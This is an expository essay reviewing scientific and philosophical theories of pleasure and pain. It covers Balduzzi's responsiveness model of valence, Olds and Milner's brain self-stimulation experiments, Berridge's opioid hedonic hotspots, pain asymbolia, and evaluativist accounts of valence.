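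This avoids the circularity that Van de Cruys found in the usual notion of reward, because physiologists can measure energy and water directly. But reducing a need is not always rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water put directly into the stomach. They suggest that animals use taste to estimate how much food or drink will reduce a need, which would also explain the appeal of saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

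Animals also eat rich food when they need nothing. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a term, *T*, to the reward from very palatable foods. They use *T* to model overeating, but because it doesn't depend on need, reward cannot consist only of reducing need. Their theory is also about what animals learn to seek, and the claim that reward in this sense feels good goes beyond it.

Human ratings provide some support for that step. The physiologist Michel Cabanac coined the term "alliesthesia" for changes in a stimulus's pleasantness that depend on the state of the body. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes fasting volunteers who kept rating the smell of orange syrup as pleasant for an hour. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose in water, their ratings fell steeply over a similar period. *Fasting for 24 Hours Heightens Reward from Food and Food-Related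 Cues* reports a related effect.

Cabanac thought warmth and cold work in the same way, feeling pleasant when they bring the body's core temperature back toward normal. But *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* cites later evidence that people can enjoy local warming or cooling when their core temperature has not changed. It also links thermal pleasure to how fast the sensation is changing. This favours a change theory, but one that allows signals from the skin to produce pleasure without any departure from normal core temperature.

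### Responsiveness and the terminal set

Balduzzi objects that in theories such as Keramati and Gutkin's, a modeller still has to choose the setpoint. In his own theory, from October 2026, he measures how well a system is doing by how responsive it is. He calculates this with a Jacobian, a table of how much each of the system's actions would change if one of its own parameters, such as the strength of a synapse, changed slightly. These actions include the firing of neurons as well as movements.

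A very simple animal might have two actions and two adjustable connections:

| Action | Change per unit change in connection A | Change per unit change in connection B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 4 | 2 |
| Calling | 1 | 2 |

To find the overall size of the table, *R*, we square the entries, add them up and take the square root. Here *R* = √(16 + 4 + 1 + 4) = 5. If exhaustion halves every entry, *R* falls to 2.5 and its natural logarithm falls by 0.69. When every entry is zero, as in death, no adjustment the animal could make would change what it does, and log *R* is minus infinity. Balduzzi calls the set of all such states the terminal set.

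The logarithm measures proportional change, so losing one unit of responsiveness counts for more when a system has two units left than when it has twenty.

Halving every entry in the table changes its size but not its proportions, or shape. Much of what is usually called organisation belongs to the shape. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) proposes that Jacobians influence the structure of experience, and defines a measure called integrity, which is zero if a system splits into parts that do not interact. In the theory of valence, a system must have some integrity to count as a single subject, but how good or bad it feels depends on changes in size. The theory therefore ties valence to changes in responsiveness, which is different from the orderliness Hebb had in mind.

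### Which changes a system feels

For Balduzzi, only self-sustaining systems can have valence. These are systems with at least one "essential variable", a quantity that affects their responsiveness, that their own actions affect, and that can move them toward the terminal set if they do not act. An animal's energy reserve and the condition of its tissue both qualify. (A language model has none, in Balduzzi's view, because nothing it does affects its power supply.)

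A falling reserve can reduce responsiveness in two ways. It can starve cells of fuel directly, or it can change a signal, such as a hormone, that makes the whole body less active. Balduzzi counts only the second as valence. Signals of this kind include the firing of pain receptors and forecasts of future energy, and he calls them internal inputs. If *u*ₖ is the strength of the *k*th signal, valence is

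*v* = Σₖ (∂ log *R*/∂*u*ₖ) × (d*u*ₖ/d*t*)

Valence is the sum of each signal's effect on log *R* per unit, multiplied by how fast that signal is changing. If each extra unit of a hunger signal lowers log *R* by 0.2, and the signal is rising by 3 units an hour, valence is −0.6 per hour. If the signal stops rising, valence returns to zero, even though the animal is hungrier than before.

The formula also divides valence among the parts of the body, weighting each part by its share of *R*². If a body has four equally responsive parts, a signal that lowers responsiveness by 1% in one of them gives a valence of about −0.0025, and a signal that does so in all four gives about −0.01. Balduzzi uses this to explain why hunger is diffuse while a cut has a location. Hunger lowers activity everywhere, but a cut lowers it most at the injured place. A cut can still hurt a lot because its signals also affect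 the rest of the body. Mixed feelings are also possible because the contributions from different signals or parts can have opposite signs.

### Why the same meal can be better or worse

In the model, energy affects activity through a multiplier of the form *m* = *E*/(*E* + *E*₀), where *E* is the energy reserve. If *E*₀ is 0.1, a meal that raises the reserve from 0.1 to 0.2 raises *m* from 0.50 to 0.67 and log *m* by about 0.29. If the same meal raises the reserve from 0.9 to 1.0, log *m* rises by only about 0.01, so the meal is almost thirty times as pleasant for the hungry eater.

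Losses count for more than equal gains. From a reserve of 0.1, a gain of 0.05 raises log *m* by 0.18, while a loss of 0.05 lowers it by 0.41. Balduzzi suggests this may be why people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones.

Most of the fuel in a meal reaches the body long after the first bite. Balduzzi can reply that the taste raises a forecast of the reserve, and that forecasts count as signals. This resembles Keramati and Gutkin's explanation of why water must pass through the mouth to be rewarding.

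In this simple model, the same arithmetic makes the pleasure of eating cancel the displeasure of having become hungry. If the reserve falls from 0.2 to 0.1 over the morning and lunch restores it, the morning contributes −0.29 and lunch +0.29. Keramati and Gutkin's rewards also cancel if future rewards count as much as present ones. They avoid the problem by making the animal discount the future, but this only explains what the animal chooses, not how lunch feels.

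### What the definitions already imply

Balduzzi tested the theory on a simulated body with an energy reserve, tissue that can be damaged, and pain receptors. A small neural network determines what each part of the body would do in ideal conditions. The model then multiplies this activity by factors for the energy signal, the energy actually available, the condition of the tissue and the signals from the receptors. Experimenters can switch each factor on or off. The results come from ten randomly generated systems.

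In one experiment, Balduzzi stopped the body from refilling its reserve, and valence grew more negative as the reserve ran down. When he also froze the energy signal, the reserve ran down just as fast and the body became less active, but valence stayed at zero. When he instead lowered the signal to half the true reserve, valence fell at once, although the body had plenty of energy. The reserve did eventually fall, because the false signal also made the body forage less. Balduzzi compares the frozen signal to a complication of long-standing diabetes in which people no longer notice the warning symptoms of low blood sugar.

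Another experiment injured one of 32 locations in the body. With everything working, valence was negative and most of the effect was at the injury. Without receptors, valence was zero and the body lost more tissue, as happens to people born unable to feel pain. In a third condition, the receptors still made the body withdraw but no longer affected its overall responsiveness, so the injury produced a reaction without unpleasantness. Balduzzi likens this to pain asymbolia, though he concedes that people with asymbolia often fail to withdraw. Activating the receptors without an injury produced negative valence but no loss of tissue, like some phantom limb pain.

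These results follow from the definitions and from choices Balduzzi made by hand. If feeling depends only on signals, blocking a signal must remove the feeling and driving the signal must produce it. The simulations show that a single set of equations can reproduce several disorders. A different theory in which pain depends on pain signals could reproduce them too, so the simulations are not independent evidence that valence is a change in responsiveness.

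### What the model learned

Other experiments relied more on learning. In one, a cue came five steps before a drain on the reserve. At first the cue had no effect, but as the system learned to forecast the drain, negative valence moved to the cue. That response faded once the cue no longer predicted the drain. An unexpected drain of the same size produced much stronger negative valence when the reserve was low. In a related experiment, for which Balduzzi had fitted the forecast in advance, valence turned negative when a false cue appeared and positive when it ended, like relief after a false alarm.

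In another experiment, the body learned how to respond to injury. Balduzzi fixed the form of the response but not its direction or strength, so the receptors could raise or lower activity, both at the injury and everywhere else. The learning rule rewarded the body for keeping its energy and tissue in good condition, regardless of how the receptor signals affected its responsiveness. The body learned to guard the injured part and to rest as a whole. When repairs used more energy, it rested more, and the injury became more unpleasant. Balduzzi concludes that a learned injury response makes injuries hurt in proportion to the energy needed to repair them.

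When he removed the receptors from this body, injury was still somewhat unpleasant, because repairs drained the reserve and the body registered this as hunger. In another experiment, the body could learn to let hunger change its response to injury. All ten systems learned to rest less when hungry, so their receptors caused less pain, but the total displeasure barely changed because more of it now came from hunger. Mice have a brain circuit with a similar effect, in which hunger suppresses pain from inflammation.

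Balduzzi then changed the learning rule to reward responsiveness itself, including the part that the receptor signals control. The body learned to become more active when injured. Injuries felt good at first, but the extra activity used up the reserve and destroyed the tissue. Valence became far worse than in the other bodies. Balduzzi calls this system a wirehead, a term for something that stimulates its own reward signal instead of getting what the signal normally stands for.

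The experiments showed that, in the model, resting is a good response to a serious injury. The claim that resting hurts comes from the definition, which counts any fall in responsiveness as unpleasant if bodily signals cause it. This is hard to reconcile with the pleasant drowsiness people feel after a large dinner, which is partly caused by hormones that signal fullness to the brain. Balduzzi could reply that the gain in energy outweighs the drowsiness, but someone whose energy reserve is already nearly full has little to gain.

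### Anaesthesia and silent strokes

Balduzzi counts only changes that pass through signals, mainly because people can lose a great deal of responsiveness without minding, as they do under general anaesthesia. He thinks this is because the anaesthetic lowers responsiveness directly and also stops the body's signals from affecting the brain. By contrast, a patient who is awake but paralysed by a muscle relaxant can suffer terribly, because the relaxant blocks movement but leaves the signals to the brain intact.

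Anaesthesia may even be enjoyable. In *Factors associated with euphoria in a large subset of cases using propofol*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave 360 patients a questionnaire before and after an endoscopy under sedation, and the average euphoria score rose from 4.23 to 8.67. This is poor evidence that losing responsiveness is pleasant, because the patients had also received a small dose of an opioid, and the researchers asked how they had felt on waking, when their brains were becoming more responsive again.

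A theorist who thinks that disorganisation hurts could reply that an anaesthetised patient has no experiences. That would explain why deep anaesthesia doesn't hurt, but not why patients feel no pain in the seconds when they are still awake and going under. Hebb might have answered, as he did about falling asleep, that the brain is moving into another kind of organisation, but this is as hard to test for anaesthesia as it is for sleep.

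Brain damage is a more serious problem for such theories, because the person usually remains conscious. The brain has no pain receptors, so a stroke can be painless, and many people never notice having one. Fanning, Wong and Fraser (2014), in *The epidemiology of silent brain infarction*, reviewed surveys that used brain scans to look for areas killed by a blocked blood supply in people without matching symptoms. Most surveys found such damage in 10% to 20% of participants. *Association of non-invasive atrial cardiomyopathy markers with cerebral stroke lesions* describes a more recent survey in Hamburg, in which 8.5% of participants had stroke lesions and 87.5% of those people had no record of a stroke. People with silent lesions are more likely to decline mentally and to have further strokes.

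Silent lesions are usually small, so a defender of Hebb could argue that they disrupt too little activity to hurt. This is less convincing for large strokes, which can badly disrupt speech or movement without causing pain. The damage to sensory pathways that Hebb described can cause severe pain even when it is small. If pain were simply lost organisation, the larger loss should hurt more. Hebb's defender therefore has to say that only certain kinds of organisation matter, or only organisation in certain places.

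Low oxygen is a similar example outside the brain. Singer and Damasio list it among the bodily states that people feel, but people often don't notice it. *The pathophysiology of ‘happy’ hypoxemia in COVID-19* cites a study of 1,099 hospital patients with COVID-19, of whom 41% needed extra oxygen but only 18.7% reported being short of breath. Ora, Rogliani and colleagues (2021), in *Happy hypoxemia, or blunted ventilation?*, explain that breathlessness depends more on the brain's drive to breathe and on mechanical changes in the lungs than on the shortage of oxygen. They add that the lack of breathlessness seems limited to the early stages of the disease.

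These cases support Balduzzi's claim that harm has to produce a signal before anyone feels it, but they do not show that the signal feels bad *because* it lowers responsiveness. Everything in the last few paragraphs is consistent with a pain signal being unpleasant for some other reason.

### What would refute the theory

According to Balduzzi, the theory would fail if something that is not a self-sustaining subject felt pleasure or displeasure, or if damage that produced no signal caused pain. It would also fail if feelings did not become more intense as *v* moved further from zero, or if a system could experience negative valence as good.

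Balduzzi also accepts that pain which persists while its signals stay constant would count against the theory. This is a risky commitment, because steady pain such as a toothache is a problem for other theories based on change. He replies that a steady pain may depend on signals that are still changing, and cites evidence that weak continuous pain tends to fade while stronger pain tends to grow as the pain pathway becomes more sensitive.

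This may work for pain that lasts an afternoon. But in Balduzzi's equations, pain that stays equally bad for ten years requires its signals to keep pushing responsiveness down at the same rate throughout. Other changes could keep the body's total responsiveness from falling, but there are limits to how fast nerve fibres can fire and how sensitive a pathway can become. If recordings from people with chronic pain showed steady signals and steady suffering, the theory would be wrong by its own standard.

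Balduzzi also predicts that the location of brain damage matters more than its size, and that damage to the thalamus, insula or cingulate, which carry signals from the body, changes how unpleasant pain is. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man known as Roger, who had lost about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala to a viral infection. When asked to keep a hand in water at 0 °C for as long as he could, he lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain ratings reached the top of the scale in three of four trials.

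Roger's pain was, if anything, worse than normal. Balduzzi could point out that Roger's thalamus and brainstem were largely intact, so signals from his body could still have had widespread effects, but then the theory needs to specify beforehand which pathways carry the important signals. The evidence from pain asymbolia does not settle this. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases. Balduzzi relies on a report of six of them, but Feinstein and colleagues note that those patients' damage often extended beyond the insula and that nobody had replicated the finding.

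Researchers could test the theory more directly by stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses and measuring the size of its response. Balduzzi suggests that the rate of change of the logarithm of this response could stand in for the rate of change of log *R*. Experimenters would then block or drive a bodily signal to find out how much of the change it causes. Nobody has yet used this method to test his account of valence.

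### Whether "worse for the system" explains "feels bad"

Balduzzi says that movement toward the terminal set is negative because it is worse for the system. A system drifts toward the terminal set unless it acts, and once there it does not come back. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) similarly argues that emotions feel good or bad because, in evolution, it is good to survive and reproduce and bad to die.

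This gives valence a direction without relying on a modeller's choice of goals, and evolution would favour creatures that avoid injury. But things can go badly for a bacterium, which Damasio and Damasio think feels nothing, so a change can be bad for a system without feeling bad. Balduzzi adds that the system has to be a subject and has to sense the change. However, a subject could presumably sense its reserves falling the way a driver reads a fuel gauge, and the theory does not explain why sensing this would feel bad.

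Balduzzi's own model makes the explanation harder to accept, because changes in responsiveness that benefit the system can feel bad, and harmful ones can feel good. When the injured body learns to rest, it saves tissue and energy, but the rest makes the injury unpleasant by lowering responsiveness. When the wirehead becomes more active, this feels good but is bad for it.

Balduzzi recognises that feelings can mislead, and says that learning or natural selection has to align them with what benefits the body. If so, being "worse for the system" may explain why pain usually accompanies injury, but not why pain is unpleasant, because the wirehead's pleasure is supposed to be just as real as anyone else's.

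Many feelings also have no clear connection with survival. Balduzzi treats positive feelings as relief from need, which fits the pleasure of eating or drinking but not the pleasure of solving a chess problem or hearing a joke. In his theory, learning affects valence only when it is driven by signals that something is at stake. Sex is hard to explain too, because it does little to keep an individual alive. Damasio's version includes reproduction, but the terminal set does not. Hebb's theory has the opposite weakness, since it explains curiosity better than hunger.

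Chandaria and colleagues raise a more general objection to theories that base consciousness on self-maintenance. Every creature known to have feelings evolved with a body it had to keep alive, so we should expect its feelings to concern survival whether or not valence requires self-maintenance. Balduzzi argues that the systems we believe to have feelings are all self-sustaining. They are also all animals, so the same reasoning would support a theory that ties valence to a particular part of an animal's brain.

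## Valence as the work of particular brain circuits

Many neuroscientists think that pleasure and displeasure come from particular brain circuits and the chemicals that act on them. On this view, sugar tastes good because of how certain cells respond to it, whether or not activity elsewhere is becoming more orderly, predictable or symmetrical. The best evidence comes from experiments in which changing a tiny piece of brain tissue alters how an animal responds to a reward. The first took place in Hebb's department at McGill University, four years after he published his theory.

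### The misplaced electrode

James Olds came to McGill in the autumn of 1953 with a doctorate in psychology and no experience of operating on animals. Hebb asked Peter Milner, the student who later added inhibition to Hebb's network, to teach him. Milner and another student, Seth Sharpless, had already looked for a part of the brain where stimulation makes an animal repeat what it has just done. They had tried the reticular formation, a brainstem network that helps keep the brain awake, but Milner recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that almost all their rats avoided the places where they had been stimulated.

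Olds aimed for the same region in his first solo operation. Once the rat had recovered, he let it wander on a table top and switched on the current when it entered a particular corner. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, describes how the rat returned to that corner more often the more Olds stimulated it there. When he stimulated it somewhere else, its preference changed. Milner would not believe that this was a reward until the rat worked for it in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that delivers rewards. The department did not own one, so he built one, and the rat quickly learned to press the lever.

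Milner then failed to repeat the result with electrodes in the place Olds had aimed for. An X-ray showed that the tip of Olds's electrode was close to the septal area, much further forward in the brain than its target. Milner guessed that Olds had bent the wires before the dental cement around them had set.

Olds and Milner (1954) reported the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, after repeating it in more rats. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives figures from later experiments. When a rat stepped on a pedal, it received a weak current for at most half a second, and had to release the pedal and press again to get more. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and at the best sites as many as 7,000.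 One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

To check that this was not just a compulsion to press, Olds made rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run took over 100 seconds on the first day but only 12 seconds on the fourth, before any stimulation that day. He also put an electrified grid between two pedals. Well-fed rats crossed it for brain stimulation even when the foot shocks were far more painful than those hungry rats would endure for food.

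The effect of stimulation depended on the site. Of 76 electrodes spread through the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats seek the stimulation, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 did neither.

### Hebb's response

In his 1950 master's thesis, Milner had already considered whether the brain has "separate structures, or overall patterns of cerebral activity, subserving pleasure sensations". Hebb had opted for overall patterns, but the new results seemed to favour separate structures.

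Hebb's theory implies that a sudden massive discharge should hurt, because it disrupts the timing of other activity. An electrode activates the cells around it regardless of what they were doing, yet rats sought this stimulation at more than three times as many sites as they avoided it. The theory also implies that pleasure ends once a pattern of activity has nothing left to develop. But rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, pressed a lever for the same current at a steady rate in daily sessions for months.

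Some details fit Hebb's theory better. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain did eventually seem to have enough. One that pressed 1,000 times in a single hour made only about 1,000 presses when it had 24 hours. Milner also mentions that rats able to control the length of the stimulation switched it off after a few seconds, then switched it on again. A change theory would predict roughly this if the pleasure comes from the onset of the current. But it would also predict that a steady current becomes neutral, and the current apparently became unpleasant, since rats learned to switch it off when an experimenter had turned it on.

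The discovery counted more clearly against the theory that reward is a reduction in stimulation, because the reward here was extra stimulation. Freud had held that theory, and many psychologists still accepted it at the time.

Oosenbrug quotes a December 1953 letter in which Hebb told his funders that the effect had appeared in four animals and that the "whole business is incredible to me". He was more reserved in print. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) says only that the result is hard to fit with the idea of a single, uniform arousal system in the brainstem. He changed his theory of motivation in the same paper to include a general drive, which he equated with arousal, but mainly for other reasons. One was an experiment in which his colleagues paid students $20 a day to lie in isolation with very little to see, hear or touch. After four or five hours the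 students could no longer follow a connected train of thought, although Hebb's theory implied that thinking should keep itself going.

Hebb kept the central idea of his earlier account, that mild stimulation attracts an animal by prolonging the pattern of activity that led to it, and strong stimulation repels the animal by disrupting the pattern. Olds's rats could fit this idea if a current in the right place prolongs whatever the rat was doing. But he would still have had to explain why a current prolongs the pattern in one part of the brain and disrupts it in another.

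### Wanting without liking

Olds's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (*Scientific American*, 1956) gave these sites a name that implies the rats felt pleasure. In *Brain Stimulation Reward*, Shizgal points out that an animal may repeat an action without getting any pleasure from it, and he cites research in which people kept working for a reward without reporting any pleasure from it. Some patients who stimulated their own brains in the 1950s and 1960s did describe pleasure, but later researchers have disputed what those reports mean.

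One alternative explanation involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release when a result is better than expected. Electrical stimulation sets off similar bursts of activity in these neurons, so the rat might learn to value the lever more and more without enjoying the stimulation. Rats will also work for light that directly activates their dopamine neurons, after researchers have made the cells sensitive to light. In one experiment, rats could get food only in a cage where strong brain stimulation was also available, and they kept working for the stimulation until they starved.

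The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "wanting", which draws an animal toward a reward, from "liking", which is what we feel as pleasure when it becomes conscious. They think dopamine is essential for wanting but not for liking. Shizgal notes that rats will press a lever to stimulate certain brain sites, but that this stimulation does not increase their liking of food and may reduce it. In humans, partly blocking the production of dopamine reduced craving for a drug but did not consistently reduce the euphoria from taking it. Long-term drug users often report still craving a drug that no longer makes them feel good.

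If this is right, Olds's rats are weaker evidence against Hebb than they first appeared, because much of their behaviour may have reflected wanting rather than liking. A circuit theorist therefore needs evidence about liking itself.

### Where opioids increase liking

Berridge's group measures liking by facial reactions. In *Hedonic Hotspots*, Smith, Mahler and colleagues explain that newborn babies, young apes and rats all stick out their tongues rhythmically when given sugar water and gape at bitter tastes. The reactions also depend on what the body needs. Rats normally gape at water saltier than the sea, but rats short of salt react to it as they do to sugar.

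To find out what controls liking, the researchers inject a tiny drop of a drug into a rat's brain through a previously implanted tube. They then put sugar water in the rat's mouth and count its reactions. Because the drug spreads, they also check how far its effects reached by staining the brain for Fos, a protein that many neurons produce when a drug activates them.

Many of these experiments use a drug that acts on mu-opioid receptors, the main target of morphine. In the nucleus accumbens, a structure near the base of the forebrain, the researchers found a region of about one cubic millimetre where the drug produced up to four times the usual number of liking reactions. This "hotspot" takes up about a seventh of the nucleus accumbens. A slightly smaller hotspot is at the back of the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. The researchers also tested anandamide,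 a natural brain chemical similar to the active ingredient of cannabis, and bicuculline, which blocks the inhibitory chemical GABA.

| Site | Drug | Liking of sugar | Eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumbens hotspot | Opioid | Up to four times normal | Increased |
| Accumbens "coldspot", further back | Opioid | Reduced | Increased |
| Accumbens hotspot | Anandamide | Doubled | Doubled |
| Back of ventral pallidum | Opioid | Roughly doubled | Increased |
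| Front of ventral pallidum | Opioid | Reduced | Reduced |
| Anywhere in ventral pallidum | Bicuculline | Not increased | Increased |

At the back of the ventral pallidum, bicuculline made rats eat as much extra food as the opioid did, but only the opioid made them like sugar more. This is a problem for any theory that ties pleasure to a general increase in activity or arousal. The opioid results also count against theories based on prediction error, since the sugar is the same and the drug gives the rat nothing new to learn about it. A defender of these theories would have to show that the drug changes the rat's predictions or how fast the rat reduces its errors.

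Damage to these sites can remove liking. After lesions that included the ventral pallidum hotspot, rats gaped at sugar as though it were bitter. Smith and colleagues mention a man whose drug overdose damaged both sides of his ventral pallidum. He became depressed, lost his craving for drugs and no longer enjoyed alcohol, although he gained about nine kilograms over the next year. Nobody knows how much of the damage was in the human equivalent of the rat's hotspot.

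Smith and colleagues separate activity that produces pleasure from activity that only tracks it. *The modern search for the Holy Grail*, for example, notes that activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracks how pleasant people find chocolate as they eat their fill. This alone does not show that the region makes chocolate pleasant. Neurons in the ventral pallidum hotspot seem to both track pleasure and produce it. They fire faster for tastes that a rat likes, including very salty water when the rat needs salt, and changing their activity changes the rat's reactions.

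The evidence that is hardest to reconcile with Hebb's theory comes from rats without a neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Hebb thought much of the activity in a train of thought takes place there. These rats still respond normally to sweet and bitter tastes, and can learn complex tasks for a reward. If pleasure were growth in the organisation of cortical activity, they should not be able to enjoy anything.

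Hebb's defender could reply that the rats lick without enjoying the sugar. This is possible, because rats with only a brainstem and midbrain react the same way, and so do babies born without a forebrain. But if facial reactions can occur without feeling, they are also less reliable as evidence that the hotspots produce pleasure. Still, the reactions of intact rats change with hunger, as people's ratings of food do, so the most natural explanation of the opioid results is that the sugar tastes better to the rats.

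### Cells that respond to good and bad events

More recent research has focused on types of cell rather than regions. In mice, the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain, has two genetically distinct populations of neurons, one that responds mainly to rewards and another that responds mainly to unpleasant events. The two populations inhibit each other. Olds had inferred a similar relationship in *Self-stimulation of the brain* (1958), concluding that rewards reduce sensitivity to pain and that punishments weaken reward.

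Researchers have found similarly specialised cells for pain. In 2019 Gregory Corder and colleagues identified a group of neurons in the mouse amygdala that respond to painful stimuli. When they silenced these neurons, the mice still pulled a paw away from something painful, but spent less time tending the paw or trying to escape. In 2025 Sukjae Kang, Sung Han and colleagues described a pathway that runs from the spinal cord through a small group of cells in the thalamus. Mice with these cells silenced still reacted to heat and pressure, but did not learn to avoid places where they had been hurt. Activating the cells made mice avoid a place where nothing had hurt them.

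In 2026 Corder's group reported on neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex that respond to pain and carry mu-opioid receptors. Silencing the opioid-sensitive cells reproduced much of morphine's effect on the pain behavior of mice, but the mice did not come to seek the treatment as they do morphine.

These experiments are far more precise than Olds's, which stimulated every kind of cell near the electrode. His problem of interpretation partly remains, because tending a paw and avoiding a place are still only behaviour. A mouse might stop avoiding a place because it no longer suffers there, or because it still suffers but fails to learn from it. The first explanation is more plausible when the mouse also tends its injury less, since tending an injury requires little learning.

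### Pain that does not bother people

Cases in which pain remains but its unpleasantness goes are especially useful, because people can say whether a pain is unpleasant. In pain asymbolia, which Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described in 1928, patients can usually tell a pinprick from a touch and will say that the pinprick hurts, but they may smile or laugh and often do not pull away. Many later researchers have attributed the condition to damage in the insula, a part of the cortex hidden in a deep fold, or in its connections with regions involved in emotion.

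Roger still found ice water unpleasant after losing most of his insula and anterior cingulate, which suggests that neither region alone makes pain unpleasant. Asymbolia may not be specific to pain. Some patients also fail to react to threatening gestures that do not hurt, so they may have lost a general concern for their bodies, as some philosophers argue. Asymbolia shows that brain damage can separate pain from suffering, but it does not identify the circuit responsible.

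Surgeons in the 1940s produced something similar when they cut connections in the frontal lobes to treat severe pain. Oosenbrug reports that patients often still noticed the pain but said it did not disturb them. If pain is a loss of organisation, one might expect the operation to make the pain worse, because it damages the brain's long-range connections. Hebb could answer that cutting the connections stops the disturbance from spreading.

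Patients who take morphine also often say that their pain is still there but bothers them less. Animal experiments suggest that one place where this happens is the anterior cingulate. When researchers injected morphine there in rats with nerve injuries, the rats came to prefer the chamber where they had received it, although they flinched from a touch as readily as before. Uninjured rats did not develop the preference. The drug therefore seems to have relieved the injured rats' discomfort without dulling sensation or being enjoyable in itself.

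Opioids do not always separate the two components in this way. In 1979 Richard Gracely and colleagues gave volunteers fentanyl, another opioid, and stimulated the nerves in their teeth. The drug reduced the intensity of the pain but not its unpleasantness. Opioids act in the spinal cord and in many parts of the brain, and their effects may depend on the dose, the kind of pain and how researchers ask about it.

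### How a small site could have wide effects

An organisational theorist can accept that these sites matter and still deny that pleasure is located in them. On this view, an opioid in the nucleus accumbens makes sugar more pleasant by changing the pattern of activity across a much larger part of the brain. Gómez-Emilsson suggests something similar when he compares the pleasure centres to tuning knobs.

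Some of Berridge's own results support the first part of this reply. When his group injected the opioid into the accumbens hotspot and an opioid blocker into the ventral pallidum hotspot, the rats still ate more, but liking did not increase. The blocker also reduced the number of neurons that the opioid activated in the nucleus accumbens. Neither hotspot could raise liking without the other. The opioid also produced liking reactions only when the rat had something in its mouth to like. Smith and colleagues conclude that pleasure comes from a circuit that works as a whole.

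But a circuit linking a few small sites is much less than Hebb had in mind, and evidence from rats without a neocortex suggests that basic liking may not require much more. An organisational theorist could reply that the relevant organisation is confined to these sites and their connections. The theory would then be compatible with the circuit view, as a proposal about what the circuit does when it produces pleasure, and it could be true.

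The ventral pallidum offers a good test of the view that pleasure depends on more widespread organisation. The opioid and bicuculline both make rats eat more, but only the opioid increases liking. Researchers could record activity throughout the brain after each drug and compare its organisation, using a measure chosen in advance. If the view is right, the opioid should change that organisation in a way that bicuculline does not.

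Kringelbach and Berridge, in *The Affective Core of Emotion*, suggest another role for widespread activity. They still trace liking to a small set of hotspots and coldspots, but propose that lasting well-being may be linked to "optimal metastability". A metastable brain forms patterns of coordinated activity without getting stuck in any of them. Researchers often measure this by treating each of *N* brain regions as a rhythm with a phase, *θₙ*, which gives its position in the cycle. How closely the regions are in step at time *t* is

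*S*(*t*) = |Σₙ e^(*iθₙ*(*t*))| / *N*

*S* is 1 when all the regions are exactly in step, and 0 when their rhythms cancel out. Metastability is the standard deviation of *S* over time. If *S* stays at 0.8 all morning, metastability is zero, even though the brain is highly synchronised. If *S* spends half the morning at 0.3 and half at 0.7, metastability is 0.2.

The proposal resembles a level theory, with flexibility as the quantity that matters. It is compatible with the hotspot account, because it concerns how well someone's life is going rather than why a particular mouthful of food is pleasant. Metastability must be calculated over a period of time, so it could not explain a sudden pain. Kringelbach and Berridge present the link between metastability and well-being as a possibility that researchers could explore with computer models of the whole brain.

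### Separating a cause from a constituent

Activity in a hotspot might cause pleasure, by setting off something else that is the pleasure, or it might be part of the pleasure itself. Most experiments so far cannot distinguish these possibilities, because turning on the hotspot should increase pleasure in both cases.

Experimenters could test whether a hotspot's activity causes pleasure or is part of it by silencing the hotspot while keeping the wider pattern of brain activity going. If a rat went on liking sugar, the hotspot would be only a cause of the pleasure. If the liking stopped at once, the hotspot's activity would seem to be part of the pleasure itself. The same experiment would test the symmetry theory by separating the pleasure centres from large-scale harmony, and it would work for any other widespread pattern too.

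Shizgal describes methods that use light to activate or silence selected types of neuron, which would make the hotspot easier to control. But nobody can yet hold the rest of the brain in a chosen pattern of activity, so a more practical first step would be to inject the opioid into the accumbens hotspot of a rat without a neocortex. If the rat's liking reactions still increased fourfold, reorganisation of the cortex could not be the cause.

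Even the full experiment would be hard to interpret in rats, because silencing the hotspot might stop the facial reaction without stopping the pleasure. Experimenters would need to run a similar test in people who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons and can report whether the sugar still tastes good.

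## Valence as what a state represents or commands

Even a complete map of the circuits that produce liking would not explain why activity in them is pleasant. Some philosophers think it is pleasant because of its content, meaning what it represents or what it directs someone to do. On their view, the organisation of brain activity carries this content the way the arrangement of ink carries the meaning of a written sentence, and a different arrangement could carry the same content.

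Content can be indicative or imperative. "The door is closed" is indicative because it describes something and can be true or false. "Close the door!" is imperative, so people can obey or ignore it, but it is neither true nor false. Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, use the example of George, whose right hand is under scalding water. Most theorists in this debate agree that part of George's pain represents a burning disturbance in his hand, but they disagree about what makes the pain unpleasant.

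### Representing something as bad

According to evaluativists such as David Bain, Brian Cutter and Michael Tye, George's pain is unpleasant because it also represents the damage to his hand as bad for him. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, extends this to all pleasant and unpleasant states, which he thinks represent things as good or bad for survival and reproduction. George can represent the damage as bad without having the concept of badness. Carruthers compares this kind of representation to the rough sense of number that people share with many animals, which lets them see that one heap is bigger than another without counting.

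Carruthers's main argument relies on a common theory of how brain signals get their content. Roughly, a signal represents whatever it carries information about, if carrying that information explains why the brain uses the signal as it does. Evolution has fixed the value of some things, such as food for a hungry animal, and animals learn the value of others. For example, someone who gets sick after eating chicken may find it disgusting for weeks. Animals benefit from choosing what feels good only because feelings tend to track what is good for them. Carruthers concludes that valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal.

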